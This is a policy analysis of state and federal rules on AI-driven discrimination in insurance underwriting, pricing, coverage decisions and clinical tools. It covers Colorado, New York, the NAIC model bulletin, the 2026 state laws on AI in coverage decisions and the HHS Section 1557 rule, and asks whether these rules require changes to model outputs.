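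*Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), in which the Colorado Department of Law (the attorney general's office) explains its draft regulations, emphasizes information. It describes documents for deployers, notices for consumers, and rights to correct data and obtain human review, and it mentions no duty to alter a model. The department did not write it as a reply to the FTC, but it amounts to an answer. By this account, the act helps people find mistakes in decisions about them, which is hard to describe as suppressing accuracy.

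The act's text supports Colorado's reading of what the act requires and partly supports the FTC's reading of what it may encourage. Arnold & Porter's advice to developers applies under either reading. The firm recommends that they be able to show that any change to a model's outputs had a legitimate reason and that they disclosed it.

### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations after adverse decisions and on the rights to correction and review. On 11 August 2026 he published a first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which also covers a new state law on chatbots.

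The August draft adds detail on what an explanation must contain. A deployer could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies", but it could cite the applicant's health condition information, which the department considers specific enough. If a risk score was a main reason for the decision, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. This would apply to an out-of-state clinic that turned down a Colorado patient because of a score.

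The draft requires developers to provide documents that give deployers "accurate expectations" of a system's known limitations and risks. The documents should also include instructions, where appropriate, for adjusting the system. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing changed outputs, and it covers only explaining to customers how to make a change. The department also warns that following the act and the rules does not guarantee compliance with federal law.

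The department released an interim draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the timetable on the day of the hearing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the interim draft kept the 1 January start. The department offered only an assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw pointed out that the assurance does not bind the attorney general. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a narrower test of when a system materially influences a decision. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

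The law's start date had not moved by 20 November 2026, when *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline for companies to comply (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

Enforcement may start later than that. McDermott reports that in xAI's federal lawsuit over the Colorado law, the attorney general agreed not to enforce either version until he has finished the rules and the court has ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction. Companies could therefore be subject to the new duties for some time before the state can penalize breaches. The agreement applies to enforcement by the attorney general, and the act does not change people's existing rights to sue for discrimination.

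## State rules on discrimination in insurance underwriting and pricing

SB 26-189 treats insurers covered by Colorado's 2021 insurance statute as already complying, so a life insurer's duties on AI come mainly from insurance law. Most anti-discrimination law requires businesses to disregard certain differences between people, but insurance law has to allow many more distinctions because insurers can't set prices without distinguishing higher risks from lower ones.

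### Equal risks and unequal burdens

Insurers may sort people by expected cost. A 60-year-old pays more than a 30-year-old for the same ten-year life policy because the older customer is more likely to die during that time. If both paid the same price, the 30-year-old would be subsidizing the 60-year-old and might not buy the policy. The insurer would then have to raise the price for the older customers who remained.

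The traditional ban on unfair discrimination allows this sorting but requires insurers to do it consistently. In life insurance, people of the same class and equal life expectancy must get the same rates. In property and casualty insurance, which covers homes, cars and liability, rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. That wording comes from a model law of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators draft common rules.

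A ban on disproportionate harm requires comparing groups instead of individuals. Suppose a life insurer finds that people with poor credit die somewhat earlier on average, and charges them 10% more. If 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants have poor credit, the surcharge raises premiums by an average of 4% for Black applicants and 2% for white applicants. The traditional rule allows this if the extra cost is real and the insurer treats people with the same risk factors alike. Under a ban on disproportionate harm, the insurer would have to justify the difference between the groups and might have to find another way to predict deaths.

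### Colorado's 2021 statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, which the governor approved in July 2021, combines the two approaches. It bans unfair discrimination based on race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits in any insurance practice, including marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims. Much of it concerns external consumer data, which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting. Examples include credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and court records.

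Under the statute, using such data, or a model built on it, is unfair discrimination if the data or model correlates with a protected trait and the result is disproportionately negative for people with that trait. The negative outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses and costs.

That last condition keeps the statute close to the insurance principle that prices should follow expected costs. If the insurer's records show that poor credit justifies an increase of only 6%, the other 4 points may be unlawful. The insurer could comply by cutting the increase to 6%, which would also bring its prices closer to its expected costs. If the records justify the full 10%, the increase may be lawful even though it falls more heavily on Black applicants. The legislature didn't say how closely a price must follow costs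 to be "reasonable". Despite this link to costs, ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) describes the definition as a departure from how insurance law has historically understood unfair discrimination.

The statute protects most traditional underwriting. Life insurers may still use medical records, family history and similar personal information that bears directly on life expectancy. They don't have to test that information unless they use it in a model that also uses external data. Title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies are exempt, and no insurer has to ask customers their race.

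The legislature left the details of testing to the state's insurance commissioner. It told him to give insurers a reasonable time to "remedy any unfairly discriminatory impact" in a model, which is the statute's clearest provision for changing a model. It also made the documents insurers give the state confidential, so a customer is unlikely to learn from the regulator that an insurer has corrected its model.

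### The Colorado rules in force

The Colorado insurance commissioner's main regulation took effect for individual life insurance in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans from 15 October 2025. The regulation requires insurers to set up systems that look for discrimination by race, but not by the many other traits listed in the statute.

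An insurer that uses external data must set up a risk management framework that its board oversees. It must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, including version numbers, and explain any material change to the inventory. It must also monitor how the models perform and document how it chooses vendors. The insurer remains responsible for these requirements even if it buys a model from a data company.

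Insurers must also have a process for answering questions about their use of external data, and must give people the information they need to respond to an adverse decision. This partly fills a gap left by SB 26-189, under which a life insurance customer whose premium rises usually gets no explanation.

Life insurers filed a progress report by 1 June 2024 and have had to submit a compliance report every 1 December since. Car and health insurers had to file their progress reports by 1 December 2025 and their first compliance reports by 1 July 2026. An officer must sign each compliance report, and an insurer that can't attest that it complies must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that use no external data file a short statement saying so.

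The regulation requires insurers to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but the Colorado Division of Insurance has not established any such requirements. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but said the Division would expect a description after that. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the Division adopts testing rules.

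For now, Colorado's regulation requires governance but no particular test, and nothing triggers its duty to fix a model. An insurer that discovers a racial gap on its own still can't safely ignore it, because the statute's general ban on unfair discrimination applies.

### How Colorado's proposed test would work

The Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a test for racial bias in life insurers' models on 27 September 2023 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023). The Division's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out the test in four stages and is the most detailed official account of how an insurer might check a model for such bias.

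Life insurers generally don't record race, so the insurer would estimate it from each applicant's first name, surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts with the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for first name and neighborhood. For example, suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighborhood, the estimated chance that the applicant is Black rises from 50% to 75%. The draft uses four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.

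If the insurer counts everyone with an estimated 75% chance of being Black as Black, about a quarter of those people will be in the wrong group. Such errors tend to make a real gap between groups look smaller than it is.

The insurer would next use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to compare approvals and premiums for each minority group with those for white applicants. It could adjust for only five factors: policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use. It could not adjust for health, so if one group had more diabetes and the insurer charged diabetics more, the difference in premiums would still appear in the results at this stage.

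**Applying thresholds.** A gap would count only if it was statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time if the groups really fared the same. The gap would also have to be large enough to matter:

| Outcome | Size of gap that triggers further testing |
|---|---|
| Approval of applications | 5 percentage points or more |
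| Premium per $1,000 of coverage | 5% or more above the average for all policies |

If the insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 87% of comparable Black applicants, it can stop testing. If it approves only 84% of the Black applicants, and the gap is statistically significant, it must test further. For premiums, suppose the average policy costs $1.00 a year per $1,000 of coverage, or $500 for a $500,000 policy. If Black customers paid $1.06, or $530 for the same policy, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would also have to test further. It would not have to if they paid $1.04.

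The significance requirement favors small insurers. An insurer with only 40 Black applicants could have an approval rate for them eight percentage points lower than for white applicants and still pass, because a gap that size could easily occur by chance in such a small group.

**Looking for a proxy.** An insurer with a large enough gap would then have to find out which inputs contribute to it. It would run two regressions on all its inputs, including health and other traditional factors, and add estimated race only to the second. For premiums and credit history, they would look like this:

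- Without race: premium = a + b × credit history + other factors
- With race: premium = a′ + b′ × credit history + c × race + other factors

The insurer compares b with b′. If credit history has a smaller effect once race is in the equation, part of its apparent effect came from its link with race, which suggests that it acts as a proxy for race. The difference between b and b′ equals c multiplied by a measure of how closely race tracks credit history among people who are otherwise alike.

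If the number for any external input changes, the Division would deem that input, and any model using it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to take reasonable steps "immediately" to remediate the outcome, then test again to show that those steps had worked. The draft doesn't prescribe a method, so the insurer could drop the input, give it less weight or rebuild the model. Traditional factors would be included in the regressions but could not fail the test. The draft counts income and felony convictions as traditional, although both can correlate with race.

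### Weaknesses and objections

The final stage has serious problems because the draft sets no minimum size for the change between b and b′. Adding any new variable to a regression on real data will usually shift the other coefficients at least slightly, so harmless inputs could fail under a literal reading.

The test could also miss a real proxy, because its regressions use the insurer's own premiums as the outcome. If the insurer calculates its premiums by adding up the listed inputs, the first equation will reproduce the premiums exactly. Adding race will then change nothing, and even an input that serves only as a stand-in for race will pass. A better test would use actual deaths or claims as the outcome. That would also fit the statute, which allows a burden on one group if it is in reasonable proportion to losses. As drafted, the test could fail an input that predicts deaths well.

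Insurers had complained about Colorado's approach from the start. In early 2023, Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers called the Division's first draft of the governance regulation "extremely prescriptive" and said its level of detail appeared unworkable, Morelli reports in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The council presented its own version of the testing rule on 17 June 2024, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The American Academy of Actuaries, a professional body, supported the state's aim of preventing unfair discrimination, but its first recommendation on the Division's draft concerned the method for estimating race.

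The Division has adopted neither version of the test. It wanted the first results by 1 April 2024, but more than two years later it was still excusing insurers from reporting any. It kept its governance rule but made some concessions. Willkie Farr & Gallagher write that the amended regulation walks back some requirements in the original draft but adds new ones.

### New York's circular letter

New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. It covers underwriting and pricing in all types of insurance and applies to AI systems whether or not they use external data. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that a circular letter sets out how the department interprets existing law, and often what it plans to enforce, but cannot change the law. Courts have historically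 given the department's interpretations some deference.

The department expects insurers to assess a model in three steps:

1. Check whether it has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected group or on people in similar situations. If it doesn't, the assessment can end there.
2. Look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for any such effect. If there is none, change how the model or data is used and start again.
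3. If there is an explanation, look for a less discriminatory input or method that would reasonably meet the insurer's legitimate business needs. If one exists, adopt it and test again.

By including people in similar situations, the department covers the traditional complaint about equal risks as well as harm to protected groups.

Suppose a life insurer that uses credit history approves 90% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants. Its adverse impact ratio, the second rate divided by the first, is 0.8. The insurer might explain the gap by showing that credit history helps predict deaths, but it would then have to look for an alternative, such as relying more on prescription records. If the alternative narrowed the gap and still predicted deaths well enough for the business, the department would expect the insurer to switch. Otherwise, the insurer could keep using credit history but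 would have to repeat the search at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2024).

The adverse impact ratio is one of several measures that the department suggests. Unlike Colorado's draft, the letter sets no numerical threshold, and insurers may choose the measures that suit their products. They should test a model before using it, at least annually after that, and whenever they make a material change. They can't rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product doesn't discriminate.

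The department answered several objections in the final letter. Debevoise had asked how insurers could test for effects on groups when they don't collect the relevant data. The department replied that insurers need not collect more data and should test only for traits they already know or can reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods. Debevoise concludes that this limits testing mostly to race and perhaps sex. Others had argued that commercial and group life policies do not always affect consumers directly. The department agreed but kept these policies within the letter's scope, pointing out that sole proprietors buy commercial insurance too.

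What makes an input a proxy is still disputed. The department tells insurers to check whether external data correlates with a protected trait in a way that may result in unfair discrimination. Some may take this to cover any correlated input, even one that also predicts risk for other reasons. Debevoise prefers a narrower reading, that an input is a proxy only if most of its predictive power comes from its link with the protected trait. On that reading, credit history would not count as a proxy for race if it still helped predict deaths among people of the same race.

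### The commissioners' model bulletin

Most other states with AI guidance for insurers have taken a lighter approach. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) approved a model bulletin that each state could issue in its own name. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, most recently Hawaii in December 2025, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own measures instead.

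In its bulletin, the NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions they make with AI. It says they should have a written program for using AI responsibly, put senior managers in charge of it and tell affected consumers that AI is in use. The NAIC "encourages" testing for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a method or threshold or specify when an insurer must change a model.

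The bulletin says that existing law requires, at a minimum, that insurers' decisions not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The commissioners thus regard accuracy and fair treatment as duties that an insurer must meet together, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that anti-discrimination rules suppress accuracy.

Trade groups objected to the word "bias", which they said was not the legal standard for their industry. One comment letter to the NAIC asked regulators to replace it with "unfair discrimination", which a model law already defines. The difference matters because a price can be biased in a statistical or social sense and still be lawful if it reflects risk. AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023) reports that the commissioners considered deleting the word or changing it to "statistical bias" but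 kept it.

As of May 2025, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) had not yet seen significant enforcement of the bulletin in the states that had adopted it.

Regulators have since begun to examine insurers' practices more closely. In March 2026, 12 states started a pilot of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions about insurers' AI systems, data and governance. Hilton reports in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticized the project before it began. The regulators planned to share a revised version at the end of August, a month before the pilot was due to finish, and then hold two rounds of public comment on it.

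A separate proposal would set up a registry of companies that sell pricing and underwriting models to property and casualty insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that insurers would still have to check and manage their own suppliers. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), regulators received 11 comment letters. Critics said that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, and that states might not keep vendors' filings confidential. They also wanted an objective definition of a material change to a model. The drafting group agreed to consider revisions. In August the commissioners hoped to adopt both projects at their fall meeting. The registry would not cover the data company that supplies the life insurer, because the proposal is limited to property and casualty insurance.

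### Which rules could require a different price

The FTC is concerned about companies that change what their models produce. Keeping an inventory of models or testing them doesn't change their output, so the table lists these duties separately from any duty to make a change.

| Measure | Governance | Testing | Changing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 21-169 | Required through the commissioner's rules | Required through the commissioner's rules | Required if its use unfairly discriminates |
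| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Required | Waiting for rules | Required only after official testing finds a problem |
| Colorado's draft life insurance test, not adopted | Relies on Regulation 10-1-1 | Required every year | Required if an external input fails |
| New York circular letter | Expected | Expected before use and every year | Expected if the gap has no legitimate explanation or a suitable alternative exists |
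| NAIC model bulletin | Expected | Encouraged | Not specified, but decisions must obey existing law |

New York's third step supports the FTC's argument most. Even after an insurer has shown that its model has a legitimate explanation, the department expects it to change the model if there is a less discriminatory option. That option has to meet the insurer's needs "reasonably", so it could be slightly less accurate than the original model. Colorado's statute supports the argument less, because it allows price differences in reasonable proportion to cost. Colorado's draft test would have strengthened the argument, because it might have required an insurer to give up an input that predicted deaths well.

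Even where a rule requires a change, the insurer is unlikely to be the one misled. If the data company drops an input from its pricing model, the insurer may well have asked for the change, and in Colorado it must document material changes to its models and the reasons for them. A life insurance applicant may not know about such a change. In New York, the insurer must tell her whether it uses AI and outside data, and that she can ask which data led to its decision. But Debevoise lists no requirement to tell her that the insurer adjusted its model to reduce a gap between groups.

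## State rules on AI in medical care and coverage decisions

Hospitals and doctors use AI tools to guide care, for example to sort emergency patients by urgency, read scans or choose which patients a nurse should call. Health insurers use other tools in utilization review, to help them decide whether to pay. A patient is more likely to notice a mistake by her insurer, because if its software wrongly recommends against her operation, she gets a denial that she can read and appeal. A patient whom a hospital's score ranks too low isn't offered extra help and probably never learns that she missed it. State legislators have concentrated on denials, and most of their rules don't regulate the model itself.

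### The 2026 laws on coverage decisions

Insurers use software to compare a doctor's request with their own criteria, and sometimes to predict how much care a patient will need. For example, a tool might predict that a woman recovering from a broken hip needs 20 days in a nursing home because that is the average for people her age. If she also has diabetes and a wound that heals slowly, she may need 30 days, so an insurer that stops paying on day 20 would be treating her as an average patient.

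Federal regulators dealt with this problem first in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to many older Americans. Since 2024 these plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances and have a clinician review denials. An industry overview, RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), describes the federal rules as the template for the states. Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and three of them were in force by early December.

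The table's entries for Alabama and Colorado are based on the statutes. Those for the other states are based mainly on RISE Health, Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). "None listed" means no such duty appears in these summaries.

| Law | Takes effect | Human review | Disclosure | Fairness or discrimination clause |
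|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | A licensed professional makes every denial, delay or modification based on medical necessity | Written disclosure in the insurer's policies; annual certification to the state | Yes |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews and approves denials based on medical necessity | To state agencies | Yes |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves denials | None listed | None listed |
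| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person makes or reviews every decision to downcode a claim | Detailed notice of downcoding decisions | None listed |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer makes the final decision to deny, delay or downgrade | Denials name the criteria used | None listed |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | A reviewer uses independent medical judgment | To the state, providers and patients | None listed |
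| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026, with two sections following on 1 January 2027 | A licensed professional makes denials based on medical necessity | Annual reports on denials made with AI | AI must be applied fairly and equitably |

Illinois regulates downcoding, which happens at a later stage than the decisions the other states regulate. Downcoding means paying a claim under a cheaper billing code than the one the doctor submitted. Insurers in Illinois may use software to flag a claim, but a person must make or check the decision to pay less. They also may not single out clinicians who treat complex or chronically ill patients.

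States differ in how much human review they require when an insurer denies care. In Alabama, a doctor or other competent professional must make every decision to deny care. In Colorado, the insurer may start from the software's recommendation if a qualified person reviews and approves the denial. Georgia requires a clinical peer to take part in the review, according to the National Law Review, and the software may not override that person's judgment. State rules are looser for approvals. In Washington, health plans may use AI to approve requests under certain conditions, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

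How much patients learn about the software will depend on where they live. Colorado insurers must tell state agencies where they use AI in the review and who checks it, but HB 26-1139 doesn't require them to tell patients. Utah insurers must tell patients and doctors, and must publish their approval and denial statistics.

These laws generally apply to commercial plans that states regulate and to the private companies that manage Medicaid benefits. Medicare Advantage plans follow the federal rules instead. Illinois also excludes self-insured plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself. The group of seven is incomplete. Manatt Health also describes a Minnesota law from August 2026 that requires human review and disclosure to patients.

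### Earlier laws in California, Maryland and other states

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another competent health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. It bars an insurer's AI from relying solely on data about groups and from discriminating, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law. Alabama and Colorado later adopted very similar provisions.

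Maryland's 2025 law HB 820 also adopted the Medicare Advantage limits, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). It says that the use of an AI tool may not result in unfair discrimination. Since 1 June 2026, a second law has required Maryland insurers to report every quarter how many requests they denied, for which types of service, and whether they used AI. The insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials, but the second law, as Silverboard and colleagues describe it, doesn't require insurers to break the numbers down by race or sex.

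Texas, Arizona and Nebraska focus on who makes the decision. Texas has the strictest rule. Its SB 815 of 2025 bars utilization reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review a denial personally. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the only basis for denying care and requires them to disclose that they use it.

### What the discrimination clauses add

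The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) has the strongest wording. It requires an insurer to certify each year that its AI "does not discriminate, directly or indirectly" against patients in violation of state or federal law. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) prohibits an insurer from using AI in a way that breaks other state or federal discrimination laws. Both also require the AI to be "fairly and equitably applied", including in accordance with rules and guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

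Neither state created a new definition of discrimination. Both clauses prohibit only what another law already forbids, even though the word "indirectly" suggests disparate impact. Colorado Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* omits this limit when it tells hospitals that AI systems used in utilization review "may not make discriminatory decisions". Because of the limit, the pressure on an insurer to change a model depends on its state's other laws.

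That pressure is greater in Colorado. The state's 2021 insurance statute prohibits some practices that disproportionately burden a protected group, even unintentionally. HB 26-1139 cites that statute and requires insurers' AI systems to keep records that demonstrate compliance with it. Suppose a Colorado insurer finds that its tool recommends ending nursing home stays sooner for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. If the tool relies on the kinds of outside consumer data the 2021 statute covers, the insurer has a strong legal reason to change the tool. Alabama has no equivalent statute, so its clause has less force even though the wording sounds stricter.

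Enforcement in Alabama is also light. An insurer can satisfy the requirements with a signed statement based on "reasonable reliance" on its own procedures and its vendors. The state can fine an insurer up to $5,000 or suspend its license, but only for repeated violations that amount to a general practice. The Alabama Legislature required periodic reviews of accuracy but no test for differences between groups, so an insurer could sign the statement without checking for such differences.

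Because of the reference to HHS, state law may change when federal policy does. If HHS withdrew its guidance on bias, "fairly and equitably" would probably require less in Alabama and Colorado. Such a clause is hard to treat as a state's own ideology because a federal agency supplies part of its meaning.

Legislators from both parties have supported these laws, although the fact sheet that the FTC quotes blames left-wing ideology in Colorado and California. Alabama's Republican legislature adopted almost the same discrimination clause as California. Washington's law passed 49 to 0 in the Senate and 94 to 0 in the House, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026).

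### State rules on tools that guide care

Most new state laws on clinical AI concern psychotherapy. Colorado and Maine let therapists use AI for administrative work and limited support, but not to make treatment decisions or talk to patients as a therapist would. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve any services that involve AI. Silverboard and colleagues add that, starting on 1 January 2027, Arizona's behavioral health licensing board will require documented consent before treatment that involves AI.

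Other laws require notice to patients. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to tell patients when they use AI to record or document a visit. Since 2025, California has required a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed provider reviews them first. Texas providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. These duties apply regardless of how a tool performs for different groups.

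California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went much further in his January 2025 legal advice on AI in health care. He warned that existing law may prohibit a system that predicts patients' needs from their past insurance claims if people who had poor access to care lose services while people who had good access get more. Such a system closely resembles the hospital score that predicts next year's spending. Bonta relied partly on a California law against discrimination in programs that receive state funds, which covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination.

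Bonta's advice creates no new duty, and a court could disagree with it. But a hospital that reads it would have good reason to ask the company behind the score whether the model treats low spending as a sign of good health. The company could then change the model to predict illness instead of spending. Of the state measures on clinical tools described here, Bonta's advice is the closest to a request for the kind of correction that worries the FTC.

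Texas's general AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent, so the company behind the hospital score would not break this law just because its model accidentally ranked Black patients too low. Insurers already subject to Texas's rules on unfair discrimination in insurance are exempt from the ban when providing insurance services.

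The Texas standard reduces the legal pressure to correct an accidental gap, but it doesn't make every correction illegal. The company could retrain its score to predict illness instead of cost without treating any patient differently because of race. Adding points to Black patients' scores would be riskier, because that would be a deliberate distinction by race. A company that wants to sell the same product in California and Texas therefore has a good reason to retrain the score instead.

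### The federal rule on decision support tools

The federal government asks hospitals and insurers for similar efforts. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. HHS issued a rule in 2024 that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule has three parts, according to the text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210*:

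- A covered organization must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another of the listed traits.
- It must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The rule applies to both coverage decisions and medical care. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists utilization management software, flowcharts, equations and medical devices among the covered tools. AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, says the rule also covers tools for prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval before treatment.

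A tool comes under the second and third duties only if it uses an input that measures a protected trait. A hospital score that includes the patient's age would qualify. A score that used only diagnoses and past spending probably would not, even if it ranked Black patients too low, because spending correlates with race but doesn't measure it. The general ban would still apply to that score, but the duty to look for problems would not, even though hospitals would find this bias harder to notice than bias from a field marked "race".

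The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained the rule in a letter to hospitals and insurers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). A hospital could identify risks by reading published research or asking vendors which inputs their tools use. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the vendor had warned the hospital and whether the hospital had used the tool as the vendor intended.

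One of the agency's examples is an older equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. The equation gave a higher estimate, indicating healthier kidneys, if the doctor recorded the patient as Black, and in one widely used version the difference was about 16%. A result of 18 for a white patient would have been about 21 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test. US patients generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below. HHS says the adjustment led to fewer Black patients being referred to specialists and placed on transplant lists. A hospital could switch to a newer equation that ignores race, or keep the old one and make sure staff don't refer Black patients later because of it.

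HHS also discusses pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip. They can overstate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, who may then get care too late. HHS suggests training staff to look at other signs of breathing trouble. The hospital doesn't have to alter the device, and nurses who know about the error will make better decisions.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights does not require any particular way to reduce risk, but it mentions staff overrides, audits, complaint procedures and notices to patients as possible measures. Its rule applies to the organizations that use these tools, not the companies that make them. The company that makes the hospital score therefore has no duty under the rule unless it is a covered organization. Its customers may still ask it for information or changes, and a hospital that asks for a correction is unlikely to be deceived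 when it gets one.

### Whether the federal rule still applies

The duties to identify and reduce risks took effect on 1 May 2025, after a change of administration. The American College of Radiology warned its members then that enforcement had become harder to predict because of shifting priorities, a reorganization of HHS and the removal of online guidance.

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's notice of the ruling, published in the Federal Register on 2 June 2026, does not list the section on decision support tools among those parts. HHS said the other provisions "remain in force".

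Seven weeks later, on 23 July, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS said it would still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, alongside other evidence. It argued that the old provisions had encouraged organizations to make decisions by race to avoid enforcement. The head of its civil rights office said the agency would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The FTC similarly argues that Colorado's law puts pressure on developers.

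LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), from an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The duties on decision support tools therefore remain in force. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS could argue that an unintended racial gap no longer counts as discrimination under either law. HHS didn't mention the tools rule in its July announcement. A hospital must still make reasonable efforts, but it has less reason to expect that HHS will penalize it for an unintended racial gap.

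This makes the federal rule weaker evidence against the FTC than it would have been in early 2025, though it still matters. The FTC's argument does not depend on motive, so a vendor that secretly corrected its model to help hospitals follow the rule could face the same accusation as one that did so to obey a state law.

### What the measures demand

The state and federal measures make four kinds of demand. Many laws make more than one.

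| Demand | Where it appears | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A human decision | All seven laws of 2026; earlier laws in California, Texas, Arizona and Nebraska | None |
| A notice | Utah, Alabama and Nebraska insurance laws; several laws on clinical AI | None |
| Use of the patient's own record | Alabama, Colorado, Washington, California, Maryland; federal Medicare Advantage rules | May require different inputs |
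| Fewer group differences | Discrimination clauses; Bonta's advice; Section 1557 rule | May lead to a correction |

**Human decisions.** A rule that a doctor must approve denials doesn't change what the software produces, so the company has no steering to disclose. The rule may also reduce mistakes. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 100 denials, and 20 are wrong. If a doctor catches 15 of the mistakes and wrongly reverses 5 of the correct denials, the number of wrong decisions falls from 20 to 10. If she approves every denial, the number stays at 20.

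Most of these laws require human review only for denials, so doctors will find wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals. This favors paying for care. An insurer could reasonably complain, but legislators chose that preference openly, and the insurer knows that a doctor may overrule the software.

**Notices.** A duty to tell patients or regulators about AI also doesn't require any change to the AI's output. The FTC seems to have little basis to object, since its own complaint is about companies' failure to disclose. But these notices usually reveal only that an insurer or doctor uses AI, not whether anyone has corrected the model for bias.

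The requirement that AI tools consider the patient's own record can change a model's output, but mostly in ways that users would welcome. For example, a woman with a broken hip gets a better prediction if the tool takes her diabetes and her wound into account. Alabama and Colorado also require insurers to review their AI periodically "to maximize accuracy and reliability", so an insurer that made its tool less accurate for the sake of fairness could violate another part of the same law.

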